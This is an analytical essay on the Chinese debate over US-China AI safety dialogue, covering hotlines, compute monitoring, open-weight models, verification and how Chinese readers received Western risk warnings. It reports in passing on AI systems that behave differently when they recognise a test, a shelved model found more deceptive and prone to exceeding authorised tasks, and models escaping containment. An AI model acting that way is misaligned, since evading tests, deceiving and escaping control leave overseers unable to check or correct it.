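Keeping chips out of the talks also has a drawback, because the proponents' terms then cover only what happens inside the talks. The November curbs on rented computing, for example, restricted the kind of cloud service that Cai wanted to protect, but they came through an ordinary export rule. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new curbs as a test of the thaw between the two countries. Cai's principles for the dialogue would not have stopped the curbs even if both governments had agreed to them, because the rule was never brought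 to the dialogue.

Keeping the talks separate from the chip dispute seems right for now, because a hotline is worth having even while the dispute continues. But a proponent who accepts this separation can promise only that the talks won't hold China back, which is a much weaker promise than saying the United States won't do so.

### Sorting six measures

The three scholars' terms suggest three questions to ask about any safety measure. Does it address a harm that crosses borders, as Cai's boundaries and Sun's shared risks require? Does it bind both sides, as reciprocity requires? And does it reduce China's capability relative to the United States, making it one of the "technology barriers" that Cai opposes? The table applies these questions to six measures. It is based on the scholars' criteria, but none of them has published a similar sorting.

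| Measure | Cross-border harm? | Binds both sides? | Reduces China's relative capability? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Yes, it could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack | Yes, if both must report | No | Acceptable |
| Exchange of evaluation methods | Yes, indirectly, through safer models | Yes, if both contribute | No, and it might help China | Acceptable |
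| Limits on open-weight models | Yes, because anyone anywhere can misuse a published model | On paper, but Chinese companies publish most of their models | Probably | Disputed |
| Compute monitoring | Yes, if it finds dangerous training | Only if inspectors count chips in both countries | Depends on the limit and on who sees the data | Disputed |
| Outside verification | Yes, if it finds dangerous models or broken promises | Only if both accept the same inspectors | Depends on what the inspectors see | Acceptable for test results, not for weights |
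| Chip controls | Partly, since they may slow some dangerous uses | No | Yes, by design | Unacceptable |

The hotline meets these terms most easily. Qi Haotian of Peking University describes a narrow version in the Chinese edition of the CISS report. The people on the line would establish whether a dangerous anomaly was real, whether it was local or still spreading, and whether someone had disguised it, but they would not try to solve the crisis or assign blame. Each side would quickly send a short form with the time of the event, the sectors affected, how confident it was about the source, any signs of disguise, and what it had done to contain the problem, none of which would reveal how to build a better model.

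Dong Ting, a CISS researcher, explains in the same report why a few hours can matter. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, one of Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's letters to President Kennedy took nearly twelve hours to decode. The two countries set up a direct line the next year and first used it during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. The line resolved none of their basic disputes, but Dong thinks it gave leaders time when they did not have to react. She wants a similar arrangement for AI-generated falsehoods, so that each government could check with the other before acting on a video that might be fake.

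Exchanging evaluation methods is almost as easy to accept. China might learn more from this than the United States would, since several leading Chinese developers report no safety results. Both sides would take some risk, because a good test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks may itself contain useful attack techniques. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and adding more as the talks develop.

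Chip controls don't meet these terms even if they make the world safer, because they bind only one side and are meant to reduce what that side can do.

### Measures that protect and restrain at once

The difficult cases are in the middle of the table, where the same measure can be a real protection and a real restraint.

Compute monitoring could enforce a limit that helps China catch up or one that prevents it from doing so. If, purely for illustration, American laboratories had 100 units of computing power for training and Chinese laboratories had 20, an equal ceiling of 50 units would require the Americans to give up half of theirs while allowing the Chinese to more than double what they have. A freeze at current levels would preserve the gap for as long as the agreement lasted. Both limits would slow the race and require inspectors to count chips.

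So a Chinese negotiator can answer the question about relative capability only for a particular agreement, not for "compute monitoring" in general. Even under the fairest limit, the count would be useful to American export control officials. Ordinary chip sales already cause this kind of distrust. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three research assistants at the centre where Cai is deputy director, explains that American rules from January require certain chips for China to pass through the United States for testing, which has increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. China would probably be even more suspicious of inspections of chips it already owns.

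Open-weight models are even harder to control, because a company can add safeguards to a model it runs on its own computers, or switch it off, but can't take back weights it has published. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that users can modify such a model without the developer's knowledge, which makes it difficult to keep the original safeguards in place. A criminal could use a Chinese open-weight model to attack a Chinese hospital as easily as an American one, so a Chinese official might want a limit without any American pressure.

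Yet a limit on open models that applied to both countries would affect China much more. Almost all Chinese models are open, and Chinese companies rely on this to spread their technology abroad, while the strongest American models are mostly closed. MacCarthy and Schonander expect China to see pressure on open models as "a backdoor way" to restrain its competitiveness. They instead recommend joint work on making these models more secure. That would be useful, but they also call securing open models an unsolved technical problem, and companies will keep publishing them in the meantime.

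The proponents mostly avoid the question of what should happen when a Chinese company is ready to publish a model that can break into banks as well as Mythos can. Cai lists open-source models among the things governments should not treat as security threats, and Sun wants more open technology for poorer countries, but neither discusses this case. Xiao's "responsible release practices" could cover it, but she doesn't say whether they would ever include keeping a model closed.

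The terms conflict over outside verification. Cai rejects both intrusive audits and the use of one country's own test results as an international standard. Both refusals are reasonable, but together they leave few ways for either country to prove that it has kept a serious promise. At the Brookings event that *China Daily* covered, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that some systems may behave differently once they recognise a test. An inspector who can only ask such a model questions may therefore miss the problem, and more reliable methods may need the deeper access that Cai rules out. Exchanges of information need much less verification than limits do, which may be why the proponents' agendas contain so many exchanges and so few limits.

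Trade law has a partial solution to a similar problem. A country that bans imported meat on health grounds may be protecting its consumers, its farmers or both, and the ban alone often doesn't show which. World Trade Organization rules therefore say that such a measure must not restrict trade more than the protection requires. A similar test for AI would be whether a measure holds China back more than its safety purpose requires. Limiting only open models with dangerous cyberattack skills would meet this test better than limiting all open models, and an equal ceiling on computing would meet it better than a freeze. But the trade organisation has panels to decide such disputes, at least in principle. China and the United States have nobody whose judgement both would accept, so sceptics who ask who writes the rules would also ask who applies the test.

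### What China gains by taking part

The sceptics also call safety talks a trap, because China would be constrained if it joined and blamed if it refused. So far the dialogue has required little of anyone, and it has not restricted which models Chinese companies can train. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue Bessent outlined in November includes no commitment to slow AI development.

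These terms address the fear that joining the talks would restrict China, but they would also leave the talks doing little about the danger. Zeng Yi thinks it would be better to slow down, and nothing in the terms would slow anyone. Sheehan makes the more modest argument that technical exchanges can improve safety without binding restraints. He gives the example of learning how to build test environments that can contain a model. That would be valuable after the escapes of 2026, but it would not settle what to do with a model that nobody can contain.

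Published terms would make it easier for China to refuse requests without being blamed. If Beijing had already said that it would share test methods and incident reports but not weights, its refusal to hand over weights would look like a negotiating position rather than indifference to safety. The proponents don't make this argument openly, but it follows from Xiao's complaint that Beijing has not stated a clear public agenda for the dialogue and so leaves the United States to shape many of the proposed topics. Her complaint appeared in English, so its readers were probably mostly foreign, but it is still unusually direct criticism of Beijing from someone at a leading Chinese university.

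Xiao's point also reverses the sceptics' reasoning. They fear that China will end up following American rules if it takes part, but Xiao's point implies that this may happen because China hasn't taken part actively enough. Neither McGuire's plan for American rules nor Bessent's needs China to take part. According to the Fudan article, Bessent said in May that the United States would put its best practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world".

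The evidence on whether taking part gives China influence is mixed. Between May and November, Bessent's stated agenda grew from non-state actors to include testing methods and an incident channel, both close to what Cai had proposed in May. But the attack on Hugging Face and the other summer incidents may have persuaded American officials to add these items without any help from China.

The history of the incident channel fits Xiao's complaint better. Chinese scholars had been asking for something like it for months, but Stanciuc reports that Bessent proposed it on 20 September. Chinese officials did not describe the mechanism or say whether they accepted it, but both governments had announced it by the end of the week. Bessent had proposed alerts about incidents serious enough to count as national security events, while the published texts mention only "incidents". China may have amended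 the wording, or the texts may simply be brief.

The nuclear agreement is perhaps the best evidence of influence. Wang and Zhu noted in 2024 that the United States had removed a promise of human control over nuclear launches from its declaration on military AI, which 46 countries supported. Within a year, Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that principle. MacCarthy and Schonander are less impressed, because they think each country had its own reasons for the policy and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

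Taking part also doesn't guarantee an invitation to the next meeting. China signed the declaration of the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, but was not among the members when a group of governments launched an international network of AI safety institutes a year later. Chinese participation in the September talks did not get chips onto the agenda either.

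The dialogue does let China block a joint text. For example, China could refuse a joint definition of a serious incident that covers only Chinese models. But it cannot block a rule that Washington writes alone or with its allies. China can also promote its own rules elsewhere, and in July it proposed global standards at the UN for assessing the cybersecurity risks of large models. However, Beijing won't be notified of an escaped American model through an agreement that leaves out the United States.

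The argument that China loses influence by staying away is therefore sound, though the influence it would gain by attending is small and mostly limited to blocking what others propose. Beijing would have more if it brought its own drafts. Yuyuan Tantian suggested an agenda for November, but the government has not publicly adopted it. If the two sides agree on which incidents they must report, comparing the final threshold with each side's opening proposal would give the first good measure of how much China gained by taking part.

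## Judging American sincerity by American conduct

Careful terms can protect China from a bad agreement, but Beijing still has to decide whether to discuss safety at all with a government that limits China's access to chips. In a fourth reply to the containment claim, advocates of talks look at what Washington does instead of why Americans warn about AI. They can criticise the United States as sharply as sceptics who cite containment as a reason to doubt the danger, because they see it as an obstacle to making AI safe.

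### Fu Ying's third level

Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, made the argument in Paris on 10 February 2025, at an event where she shared the stage with Yoshua Bengio. According to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), she said that most people think about AI safety on two levels: the risk from existing uses, in areas such as finance and health care, and the risk from the technology's further development. She then described years of American efforts to block China's technological progress and called geopolitical interference a third level of concern.

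She asked her listeners to imagine two lines on a graph, one for technology, rising ever more steeply, and one for relations between China and the United States, falling. The lines have now crossed, so the two countries are drifting apart just when they most need to cooperate. Fu (2025), in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, adds that this should never have happened but that people now see it as almost inevitable.

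Fu says she told Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, something similar in Beijing in 2019. By her account, she said that people could keep AI under control if China and the United States worked together, but that if countries used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". If she remembers correctly, she was making this argument three years before the chip controls, so she didn't invent it in response to them.

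Fu accepts that the United States is holding China back, but sees this as a reason to worry more about AI, whereas a sceptic might see it as a reason to distrust American warnings and ignore them. Fu argues that holding China back makes it harder for the two countries to warn each other of accidents or agree on limits, which makes AI more dangerous.

Fu was speaking to foreigners who had asked her about cooperation, so reading her remarks as an answer to the sceptics is an inference. Two days later she told French journalists that AI "should not be used to promote hegemony", according to China Daily's *Cooperation key to global AI development* (2025). Her argument also requires little of Beijing, because if American policy is the obstacle, only Washington can remove it. A Chinese official who would rather not discuss safety could go on citing interference for years.

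Her position later hardened. Fu writes in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, an undated essay in English, that the current American administration keeps imposing restrictions meant to hold back China's technology and has "shown little willingness to engage" with China on AI governance. She mentions a Chinese framework from September 2025 but not the dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in May 2026, so she probably finished the essay between those dates. The dialogue has since made her complaint about engagement outdated, but the restrictions continue.

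Fu also praises some American conduct outside the government, calling the progress of the talks between CISS and Brookings encouraging. In those talks, scholars from both countries have worked on rules for AI weapons, including a ban on using them against nuclear power plants and large dams.

By September 2026 a much more powerful official, state security minister Chen Yixin, was combining the same two complaints. He warned about the dangers of AI and accused "certain nations" of using their advantages to hinder other countries' innovation, as BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) reports.

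### Xiao Qian's complaints about both governments

In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, first published on 22 April, Xiao Qian (2026) argues that the focus of American policy has moved from ethical risks and harmful algorithms to strategic competition and control of technology. Talk of safety continues, she writes, but it is "increasingly fused with national security considerations". In her account, American policy now combines safety and security, much as the Chinese word *anquan* covers both.

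Xiao's main example is distillation. She describes it as a common technique of uncertain legality that American companies have also used on each other, and says that Washington has turned a dispute about intellectual property into one about national security. Some American officials and companies argue that distilled models could help with cyberattacks or disinformation. Xiao reports this argument without assessing it. This is a gap, because a distilled model that lacked the original's safeguards would be a real safety problem regardless of who raised it.

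Two days after Xiao's essay appeared, the State Department instructed American diplomats around the world to raise distillation with foreign governments, according to a Reuters report that accompanies a reprint of the essay.

Xiao's essay of 3 September is more even-handed. She finds it encouraging that the Trump administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security in June, and that Xi devoted one of the four parts of his July speech to safety. She then says both countries undermined this progress. After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies over suspected distillation. The United States also restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters on cybersecurity grounds. Meanwhile, a Chinese national database of software flaws reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's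 Claude, and Alibaba told its staff to stop using the model.

Xiao concludes that both governments' policies contradict their stated aims. Washington wants to discuss shared risks but increasingly treats Chinese frontier AI as a threat, while Beijing asks for technical talks but hasn't publicly said what it wants from them. Washington's fault is more serious, since it can cost Chinese companies a great deal of money and Beijing's is mostly a failure to prepare. But Xiao still counts China's conduct as part of the problem, which a sceptic in Beijing would seldom do.

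### No new sanctions just before talks

Xiao asks for a political environment in which the official dialogue could succeed. She wants governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions right before a meeting, stop describing every advance in AI as a move in a rivalry, and let technical experts keep working together. Her request about timing is modest, because she doesn't ask Washington to lift existing controls or promise never to add more.

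American timing in 2026 was poor by this standard. The State Department sent its instructions 19 days before Trump arrived in Beijing. About two weeks before the September summit in Washington, ABC News reports, the FBI and two other agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. The curbs on rented computing took effect on the day of the November summit in Shenzhen. The first two actions were accusations rather than restrictions, so only the curbs clearly break Xiao's condition, but they came in the month when the next round of the AI dialogue was due.

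The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily has judged an American company in a similar way. Its article *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) calls the company's May policy paper "inexplicably ill-timed" because the paper appeared while Trump was in Beijing.

Xiao's condition would become harder to meet if the dialogue went well and officials met more often. If they met every two months, and each meeting had to follow a month without new controls, Washington could introduce controls only half of the time. American officials would probably see this as a concession made in return for the talks, as they would a request to relax existing controls.

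### Xiao's view of the slowdown proposal

Xiao questioned Amodei's motives when he published his slowdown proposal. On 13 September she told the Global Times that Anthropic faces growing competition from Chinese open-weight models, which challenge its closed ones on cost, performance and popularity with developers. She said Amodei wants to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models and technologies in order to protect his company's advantage.

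One of the leading advocates of talks agrees with the sceptics about Amodei, and said so ten days after calling for cooperation with Washington. The two positions are compatible because she was explaining the restrictions and did not deny the danger. Anthropic also does not speak for the American government, and Trump had rejected slowing down.

Commercial rivalry could explain why Anthropic would want to restrict Moonshot or DeepSeek, but it is a poor explanation for the parts of the plan that would slow Anthropic's own models or give outsiders the access that employees have. The newspaper's brief paraphrase of Xiao's comments does not cover those parts, although she may have said more in the interview.

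According to Chen, Xin Qiang of Fudan told the same newspaper a day later that nobody should use AI governance to lock in today's technological lead or hold other countries back. He was objecting to how such a policy might work, whatever its motive. His objection is easier to check than a claim about what Amodei privately wants, because one can ask whether any given rule would still make sense if China were ahead.

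### What to look for

The sceptics also judge American sincerity by conduct. Global Times reporters pointed out that the companies calling for a slowdown had not slowed down. On 30 August the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian ruled out "substantive" talks until Washington had shown that American AI companies answer to the same requirements on safety, disclosure and audits, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The account also wanted the participants to decide together what separates a real security threat from technological competition. The two governments still held their first dialogue three weeks later.

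To use conduct as evidence, one has to say in advance what each motive would lead a government to do. Fear of AI and a wish to contain China are not opposites, so there are four possibilities:

| What the government wants | Rules that cost American developers | Restrictions on China |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety only | Yes | Only where they reduce a danger |
| Containment only | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |
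| Neither | No | No |

The sceptics mostly cite restrictions on China. These are good evidence that Washington wants to contain China, but they can't show whether it also fears AI, because the same restrictions would be expected under both the second and third rows. To tell whether it does, a Chinese observer has to look at measures that are costly for American companies and give the United States no advantage over China.

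### The American record in 2026

There is plenty of evidence of containment. It includes the accusations and curbs already mentioned and Bessent's threat of sanctions, although a threat is weaker evidence than a penalty. The accusations of distillation are weak evidence about whether American concern about safety is sincere, since almost any government would object if it thought foreigners were copying its companies' products.

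Federal leaders have shown less concern about safety. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), a Fortune article. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for some guardrails but said Congress would not lead the way in regulating AI safety. These remarks are a problem for proponents who want a serious partner in Washington. They also don't fit the claim that Washington exaggerates the danger to restrain China, because Trump and Johnson were playing it down.

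American states have done more. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report a critical incident within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

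Together these laws cover safety, disclosure and audits, the three things Yuyuan Tantian asked about. They impose costs on American companies and do little to slow Chinese ones, so containment is a poor explanation for them. But state legislators do not run the chip controls or attend the dialogue, so a sceptic could fairly reply that China can learn little about the White House from their sincerity.

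One American company, OpenAI, also gave something up when it shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal found that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This is some evidence against the view that companies only talk about safety, though not strong evidence, because customers don't want a deceptive model either and OpenAI released a successor in November.

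The June order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models is harder to classify. Technology analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune (2026) that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality. The order shut out Chinese users, but also users in allied countries such as Germany, whom a policy designed only to contain China would not have needed to exclude. But Americans kept their access, so the order did not treat the models as too dangerous for anyone to use.

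Proponents have made surprisingly little use of the evidence in Washington's favour. The clearest example is Xiao, who credits the June order and memorandum on AI security but notes that they place safety within a national security framework, the same mixture she had criticised in April. No proponent seems to have cited the state laws or OpenAI's shelved model as evidence that American concern is sincere. The shelving came after Xiao's September essay, but California's law had been in force for eight months by then. Proponents who ask people to judge the United States by its conduct would be more convincing if they also reported what it does well.

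Fudan University's analysis of Anthropic shows that Chinese scholars can be fair about American proposals without endorsing them. It explains that the company's idea of a pause required leading laboratories in several countries to stop together, with effective verification, because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind. It also treats Anthropic's record on safety as long-term positioning.

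### The same test for Beijing

China's conduct is similarly mixed. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that in September Beijing rejected Amodei's plan while releasing an updated framework for AI risks. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, told the newspaper that China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and is not receptive to a pause shaped by American companies. The two governments also agreed at their September summit not to slow anything down. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, notes that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said that this was China's position too. Refusing to slow down is therefore as much evidence against China's concern for safety as against America's.

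On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

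An American who reasoned like a Chinese sceptic could easily find a hidden motive in the Chinese draft. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, though a criminal can download a published model more easily than buy one under contract. So the controls would do less to prevent misuse than to keep unpublished technology in China. A more generous reading is that Beijing wants to reduce misuse, protect its advantages and keep its open models popular abroad, and that the draft partly serves all three aims. Anyone who reads the draft this generously has to consider a similar reading of the American chip controls.

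The draft's timing was also poor. China published it less than four weeks after the first round of the AI dialogue and about five weeks before the Shenzhen summit. It may not break Xiao's condition, because it was a proposal and was broader than a sanction on one country. But an American official who wanted to complain about new technology restrictions between meetings could now cite a Chinese example.

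Chinese advisers sometimes sound much like the American politicians they criticise. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" and that worries should not lead to restrictions that hold it back. But Gao also wanted regulation that makes AI trustworthy, and Johnson wanted guardrails, so neither statement shows that its speaker's government is pretending to care about safety.

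### Governments with two motives

The 2026 record of the United States as a whole best fits the third row of the table, but different parts of government made the policies. State legislators wrote the safety laws, the FBI and other agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation, and the Commerce Department issues the chip rules. Aims also conflict within the federal government. Fudan University's account of the May summit describes Washington as torn between letting American companies sell second-tier chips in China and stopping Chinese companies from closing the gap. The Treasury official who leads the AI dialogue also oversaw the latest curbs, so tracing each policy to its author would not always separate the motives.

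Cai Cuihong told Guancha that the last three American administrations differed in emphasis but all treated China as the most important competitor in AI. She is probably right, but administrations that share this view can still disagree about what to do. One could regard China as its main rival and still warn it about an AI model that has escaped human control, just as Washington kept a hotline with Moscow during the Cold War.

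Observers who find sincere belief implausible may also misread American conduct, because they look for a commercial motive behind every policy. In the ChinaTalk essay *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) argues that political analysts in Beijing study American balance sheets and opinion polls but often miss the strength of American convictions and the conflicts between Americans. She describes telling a Chinese man with a long career around AI that Amodei simply believes democracies should lead in such a powerful technology. He was baffled and asked whether there was really nothing else.

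More contact would give both sides better evidence. In May 2026, the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?*, a podcast that Xiao hosted, discussed how dialogue can make policy more predictable even between competitors. If China can learn from experience what Bessent will do, it doesn't need to know what he privately thinks about AI.

The new channel for reporting incidents would provide the most useful experience. If Washington told Beijing within hours that an escaped American model was behind a break-in at a Chinese company, the report would embarrass an American developer and give the United States no advantage over China. It would therefore be better evidence of sincere concern than a speech. If the escaped model were Chinese, the United States would have the same reason to watch how Beijing responded.

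## How the replies have been received in China

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether the proponents' replies change minds in China. Indirect evidence, such as Chinese media coverage of AI risk, online posts and government actions, suggests that people there are willing to consider the danger but have little trust in the Americans who warn about it. That trust may have fallen during 2026.

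### Western warnings in the Chinese technology press

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) presents the best study of Chinese coverage, by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute. The study covers 61 articles and online discussions from mainland China about four Western essays.

A sceptic could object to something in all four essays. *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that the United States should keep its dominance through an AI version of the Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, suggests that states may deter each other from building superintelligence. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario in which China and the United States race towards superintelligence. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published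 in January 2026, sets out the risks of powerful AI and describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.

The researcher found that 85 per cent of the Chinese items took no position on the essay they discussed, and that most summarised the risks seriously and accurately. AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, called Amodei "gentle and elegant". *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay probably had more than a million Chinese readers each, and discussions of Amodei's essay on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, drew nearly 280,000 views.

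Only 43 per cent of the items mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays, with 60 per cent for *AI 2027* and 18 per cent for Amodei's essay. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated almost all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Party. A recruitment firm's translation changed the Party to "large state entities". The originals are freely available in China and some outlets discussed the rivalry openly, so the researcher thinks that individual editors made most of these cuts to stay out of trouble. Some editors may also have thought that their readers cared more about the technology than about geopolitics.

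These omissions make the study a poor test of the proponents' replies. The first reply is that readers should separate a warning from the motives of the person giving it, but Chinese editors often removed the evidence of motive. Someone who read Amodei's edited text calmly had not rejected the containment claim, because the text gave them little reason to think of it. The study also does not compare the tone of items that mentioned the rivalry with that of items that left it out, which would have been a better test.

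Still, the study shows that Chinese readers will take an argument about AI risk seriously when it doesn't include a demand to hold China back. That is encouraging for proponents, who mostly make the argument without such a demand. Some of those readers may have felt misled in September, when Chinese media put the chip restrictions in Amodei's slowdown proposal in their headlines, though there is no direct evidence that they did.

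Chinese readers sometimes encounter the advocates through coverage that focuses on someone else. In April 2026 Xue Lan and Zeng Yi spoke at a panel on existential risk organised by the American senator Bernie Sanders. A commentary that ran on several Chinese sites focused on Sanders's fears and his proposals for a treaty.

### A DeepSeek researcher's post

On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his proposal, Liu Shengyu wrote about the future of AI on his personal WeChat blog. Liu works at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, where he writes kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. He expected AI to write them as well as he does within six months to a year. He thought society might end up with either communism, where everyone shares in the gains, or something like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few technology companies control the best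 AI.

Liu did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share their models cheaply and openly. "To put it dramatically", he wrote in a post, Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The post had more than 100,000 views within two days, according to the Korean news site iNews24. Liu then wrote that the post's original purpose had not been to attack Anthropic and that the views were his own.

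In her ChinaTalk essay, Zhang reports that prominent outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, covered the post sympathetically and that the comments were overwhelmingly supportive. Some commenters called Anthropic "techno-fascist" and "barely human". Others dismissed Amodei's warnings as tired alarmism, which is closer to the charge that the concern is insincere.

Liu's own complaint is that American companies keep the best models for themselves. He is worried about AI, but he keeps working on it for much the same reason American developers give, because if he slowed down, other companies would carry on and the result would be the same. Telling him that a self-interested warning can still be true would not answer his complaint. To persuade him, proponents would have to explain how safety rules could leave room for open models, and their proposals are vague about that.

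Zhang describes two sources of the distrust. The Beijing analysts find it hard to recognise American convictions because of a habit, inherited from the Maoist period, of looking for coordinated plots. Chinese technologists, by contrast, thought they shared a practical, optimistic outlook with their American colleagues, and are now discovering that some of those colleagues believe they are fighting a new Cold War. Zhang thinks this discovery explains the anger. If she is right, the people in China who know American researchers best are becoming harder to persuade.

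Chinese suspicion of American motives may be recent. In *Chinese AI*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Cognitive Revolution, the host credits Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, with observing that Chinese AI circles showed less fear of the United States than American ones showed of China. Chinese opinion of Anthropic was mixed in early 2026. In February, the company accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its models on an industrial scale, and in the same week it refused the Pentagon's demand to remove safeguards from Claude. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* quotes a comment that pitied "idealists like Anthropic" as people destined to be crushed by power.

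Some of the distrust is older, however. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* includes a Chinese commentary from February 2025 that said Amodei wanted dialogue only on Western terms.

### Why the comments prove little

Zhang's evidence shows that some people are angry and that their anger can be published, but not how common that anger is. People who comment on a DeepSeek researcher's blog probably already like DeepSeek, and people with strong feelings are more likely to comment. Page views don't measure agreement either, so the 280,000 views of the Zhihu discussions about Amodei's January essay aren't evidence of support for him.

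Censorship distorts the sample further. Liu broke off his own description of communism because he worried the post would not get past the censors. Comparing the calm coverage that AI Frontiers describes with the anger that Zhang describes is also an unreliable way to measure change, because the calm coverage comes mostly from articles about edited essays and the anger comes from comments on an attack.

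Surveys would be better evidence of how the replies have been received, but the few that exist ask about AI's benefits and risks instead. In September, Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) cited a finding that 69 per cent of Chinese people think AI's benefits outweigh its risks. On the podcast, Tse described a survey of students in which about 80 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm. He also mentioned a survey of the public, taken after ChatGPT appeared, in which respondents accepted that artificial general intelligence could pose an existential risk but wanted it developed anyway because they thought people could largely control the danger.

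None of this shows how many Chinese people believe the containment claim, since someone can be optimistic or frightened about AI whether or not they trust Americans. Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, attributes the difference in how threatened young people feel mainly to their job prospects and economic outlook, which have nothing to do with American motives.

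No one seems to have published a survey that gives two random groups in China the same warning about loss of control, attributed to an American company for one group and to a scientist such as Zeng for the other. If the second group took the warning more seriously, that would show that pointing to Chinese scientists who share the concern has some effect.

The belief that people can control AI is also a reason for scepticism unrelated to containment. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times article by Lily Kuo, describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, imposing an internet blackout and arresting those responsible. Anyone who expects this to work won't find talks with Washington urgent, however sincere the Americans are. The best answer is probably that Beijing can't shut down an American model running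 in an American data centre, but proponents of talks have not said so in these terms.

### Safety researchers and the ministries

Advocates of the talks don't need to persuade the public if they can persuade the officials who run AI policy, but their prospects with those officials look mixed. In a September analysis for the Special Competitive Studies Project, Channing Lee argues that the main debate in China is between control and speed, whereas in the United States it is between safety and speed.

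Lee places Chen Yixin's Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration on the side of control. They worry most about AI weakening the Party's command of information and social order. Chen's September essay listed six categories of risk, beginning with political security, which included the danger that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the industry ministry are on the side of speed. They run a programme called "AI+", which aims to raise the usage rate of AI agents and new smart devices above 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

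Lee finds a smaller community, centred on the science ministry, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the universities, that is concerned with frontier risks. It appears to have much less authority than either of the other groups. She sees little sign of support for restraint in the armed forces' published doctrine.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, founded the project Lee works for to strengthen the United States in its technological competition with China. An organisation with that aim has some reason to conclude that China won't restrain itself. But Lee includes evidence on the other side, such as the Cyberspace Administration's recognition of loss of control in its latest framework, and she admits that her two camps overlap.

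Concordia AI has reached a similar judgement about the World Internet Conference, an important forum with close ties to the Cyberspace Administration, even though it would presumably prefer to report the opposite. Experts have discussed frontier risks there, but Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, notes that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety. It concludes that experts, and not yet top political leaders, were driving the discussion.

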